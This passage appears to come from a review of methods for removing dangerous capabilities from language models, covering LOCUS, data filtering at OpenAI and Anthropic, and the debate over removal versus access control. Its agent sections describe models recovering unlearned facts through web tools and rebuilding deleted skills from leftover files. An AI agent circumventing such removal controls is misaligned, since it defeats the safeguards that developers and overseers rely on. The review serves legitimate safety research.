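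This definition conflicts with what developers usually want from removal. Virology papers teach dangerous facts, but they may also teach a model how to interpret experiments in general. A model retrained without those papers could lose some of the facts and some of the skill. If a developer removed the facts and kept the skill, the result would differ from the retrained model, so Yoon and colleagues would not call it unlearning.

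They don't object to the aim, but they complain that it depends on a policy choice, such as whether a model should withhold only instructions for making a weapon or also the chemistry behind them, while the word "unlearning" suggests that the influence of particular data has been removed. They classify WMDP as a test of whether a capability has been suppressed.

### Removing capabilities measured by WMDP

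The newest methods promise to remove capabilities, but their tests mostly measure facts. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, introduced LOCUS, which tries to change only the parts of a model that a dangerous capability depends on. It starts with pairs of questions on the same topic and in similar wording, one hazardous and one harmless. For each part of the model, it swaps the activations between the two questions and calculates

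importance = *N* + β*S*,

where *N* is how much the model's preference for the right hazardous answer falls when the part receives the harmless activation, *S* is how much that preference rises when the harmless question receives the hazardous activation, and β sets how much *S* counts.

In the important parts, LOCUS then finds the directions along which the activations for hazardous and harmless questions differ most. It compares these with the directions that ordinary, useful text relies on. The overlap between them is

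Ω = average of cos² θᵢ,

where the θᵢ are the angles between the two sets of directions. If there are two hazardous directions, one at 45 degrees to the useful set and one at 90, the overlap is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. LOCUS weakens only the part of the hazardous directions that lies outside the useful set. It then trains the model further to forget, while avoiding changes that would affect useful text.

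Das and Roy found overlaps of about 0.19 to 0.32 in three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights. This is direct evidence of entanglement, meaning that capabilities a developer wants to separate share internal structure. The overlap is far from complete, but it is much larger than unrelated sets would have. If the useful text relied on a few dozen of several thousand directions, two unrelated sets would overlap by only about 0.01.

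In Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered the average WMDP score from 62.1 to 38.9 per cent and kept 95.8 per cent of the model's performance on general tests. Gradient ascent across the whole model lowered the score to 39.8 per cent but kept only 87.4 per cent of general performance. Guessing scores 25 per cent on WMDP, so the model still had more than a third of its original lead over chance after LOCUS.

Removing more of the hazardous knowledge also did more damage to general performance. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, allowing 1 per cent of the weights to change lowered the WMDP score to 41.2 and kept 96.1 per cent of general performance. Allowing 5 per cent to change lowered the WMDP score by only another 2.4 points, while general performance fell to 91.8 per cent. Retraining on hazardous material restored much of the lost knowledge, though more slowly than after the other methods. Das and Roy describe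 this as resistance to recovery rather than permanent deletion.

LOCUS didn't test the skills that matter most in computer security. Its search for important parts of the model uses the model's preference among multiple-choice answers, so it finds whatever helps the model choose the right option. The score for computer security fell from 61.7 to 39.9 per cent, but Das and Roy didn't test whether the model could attack a practice system. Their general tests didn't include writing programs either, so the results can't show whether the model lost a useful skill or kept a dangerous one.

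Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, argue that different capabilities need different unlearning methods. They compared dangerous knowledge with toxicity, the tendency to write abusive text. A method designed for dangerous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3 per cent, while one designed for toxicity reduced it by 6 to 24 per cent across four models.

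One cause seems to be that models represent toxicity differently from layer to layer. The researchers trained a probe to find the direction in each layer that separates toxic text from other text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions in most pairs of layers were only weakly similar. Their method therefore works on several layers at once and trains the model so that its activations on toxic text no longer point along each layer's toxic direction.

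Atil and colleagues tested toxicity in text the models wrote, but they tested dangerous knowledge with WMDP. Toxicity is also more of a tendency than a skill, since a model that stops writing insults may still be able to write them. The comparison suggests that a method for removing facts may not work on other targets, but it doesn't show what kind of method would remove a skill such as hacking.

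### Agents that look up what they have lost

Many models now work as agents that can search the web, run programs and save files. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could recover facts about public figures that its model had unlearned. They used the unlearning method NPO on Qwen3-4B and scored each answer by how much of the correct answer's wording it contained.

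| Score on facts to be forgotten | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.7 | 74.6 |
| After NPO | 44.6 | 68.6 |
| After NPO and training not to look the facts up | not reported | 47.5 |

With tools, the unlearned model gave more of the supposedly forgotten facts than the original model had given without tools. In a way, this is a success for removing facts while keeping skills, because the model could still search, read and report. But it also shows that such a removal gives little protection when the facts are easy to find.

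For the last row, Chen, Liu and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning in simulated searches. The model earned a point for declining to answer a question about the forgotten facts, lost two for revealing the answer, and earned points for using tools properly on other subjects. This teaches the model not to look for certain facts but doesn't change what it could find. Its score on related facts it was supposed to keep also fell, from 60.6 to 55.8. The experiments concern facts about people and books, so they don't test whether a model can lose a skill.

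Chen, Liu and colleagues cite ToolDelete, a method by Cheng and Amiri (2025) for making a model forget how to use a tool. This is closer to removing a skill, but a model that can read instructions might relearn the tool from its manual.

An agent can also have skills stored outside its weights, as saved programs, instructions and tool descriptions. *OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after someone deletes such a skill from the agent's official list. Old conversations, archives and memory files may still contain enough to rebuild it. In the paper's benchmark, the deleted skill could be rebuilt in all 88 test cases.

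Their defence removes leftover copies and then tracks how the agent uses any that remain. The agent may read or summarise an old file, but the defence can block it from turning the contents into a working tool. This reduced the successful cases from 88 to 10, and the agent still completed all 64 ordinary tasks in the main test.

This benchmark goes beyond multiple choice because a case counts as successful only if the agent produces a specific effect, such as saving a working program or registering a tool. But Shan and colleagues use "skill" for something stored in the agent's files, and they do not change the model's weights. Every test case also starts from leftover material, whereas a model that programs well might rewrite the deleted tool from scratch. Blocking that would require either a monitor that recognises the new tool or a model that is worse at programming.

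### What companies have done

According to its *gpt-oss* documentation, OpenAI filtered the training data for harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. It reused the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) filters it had built for GPT-4o. The data also emphasised science and programming, so the company was trying to remove a narrow subject while strengthening general skills.

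OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* reports that the larger of the two models stayed below the company's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry and in computer security. Even after OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be dangerous, the model did worse than o3, an earlier model also below the threshold. These results don't show how much the filter contributed, because OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other models rather than with an unfiltered version.

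Anthropic did make that comparison in an experiment. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, with and without material that a classifier had flagged as relevant to CBRN weapons. Filtering lowered the score on WMDP from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25, so the model lost

(33.7 − 30.8)/(33.7 − 25) = 33 per cent

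of its lead over chance. Its performance on general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics and harmless science didn't fall significantly. As in most of these studies, the test of dangerous capability was multiple choice, and the code test measured how well the model predicted code rather than whether it could write a working program. The researchers also hadn't tested whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

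Choosing what to filter was difficult. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to look for forbidden content, was the best classifier on artificial examples. But when the researchers added it as a second check on real training data, the filtered model's score on dangerous questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real documents differed too much from the artificial examples, and that "harmful" is hard to define in a prompt.

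Anthropic's later statements don't indicate a firm commitment to removal. GRAM, its method of removable modules, isn't in any of its production models, and Anthropic says "we're not sure it ever will be." Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, describes filtering of illegal content only in general terms and doesn't mention weapons. The form it follows has no question about hazardous knowledge, so the omission is weak evidence about whether the company filtered any.

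Other companies describe different safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) says the company trained the model on general-purpose data, then taught it to refuse certain requests and added filters for users' inputs.

Outsiders can't easily check whether or how companies filter their training data. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could certainly do so but are "incredibly secretive" about it (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that some developers reported filtering for safety, but none had described their methods.

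### When the dangerous and useful capabilities are the same

Anthropic warns that some dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. One possible reason is that a network happens to store two capabilities in the same weights, as the overlap measured with LOCUS suggests. Better training might reduce this overlap, which is the aim of GRAM.

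The other reason is that useful and harmful tasks can require the same ability. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the person means to fix it or exploit it. Even a network with perfectly separate modules would have to keep that skill to defend a system, and an attacker could then use it. The purpose and some of the last steps differ, and a developer can try to control these by checking who is using the model and what they ask it to do.

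Biology has the same problem to a lesser degree. Anthropic points out that knowledge of virology can help a researcher make a vaccine or an attacker make a pathogen. But a developer could withhold the most hazardous details and keep the general biology. The filtering experiments suggest that small models trained this way can still answer harmless questions well. It is less clear whether this holds for advanced research, because the experiments didn't test the models on it.

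### Disagreement over removal

The case for removing dangerous knowledge is strongest for models with open weights, because developers can't monitor how people use them, and users can undo most other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues argue that developers should start by removing dangerous material from the training data, since a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help someone make one, even if it never refuses.

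Others see removal as one layer of protection among several. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* tested models trained on biological data rather than ordinary text. Fine-tuning sometimes restored the withheld knowledge quickly, and simple probes could find hazardous information in what the models had learned from the remaining data. Scale Labs concludes that filtering isn't enough on its own. Maiwald and colleagues similarly found that protein models can learn some of the information they need about viruses from other proteins. It is less clear that a language model could infer the details of a withheld procedure in the same way.

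A company that hosts its own model can monitor its use and give some users more access than others. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* recommends that models refuse some biology questions from the public but answer them for verified researchers, and always answer harmless ones. Refusal rates for the dangerous questions varied by more than 90 percentage points across the 52 models tested. A user refused by one model may therefore get an answer from another, and the same would be true if only one developer removed the knowledge.

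The main argument against removal is that it takes away too much that researchers and defenders need. A narrow filter may leave most of the danger, as in Anthropic's experiment, where the filtered model kept two-thirds of its above-chance performance. A broader filter removes more of the danger but also removes ordinary science. Chen, Tucker and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering did most of its damage to harmless chemistry and biology. The harm could be greater still in computer security, because removing a model's ability to find flaws would deprive defenders of it, while attackers could use other models.

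Supporters can reply that not everyone needs the same model. A developer could offer the public a model without advanced virology and give vetted laboratories one that has it. GRAM would require training only one model to do this, while filtering would require training two, which Anthropic considers too expensive for its largest models.

This arrangement suits biology better than computer security. Relatively few people need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, so a company could plausibly check them all. Millions of people write software, and most of them need a model that can find mistakes in code.
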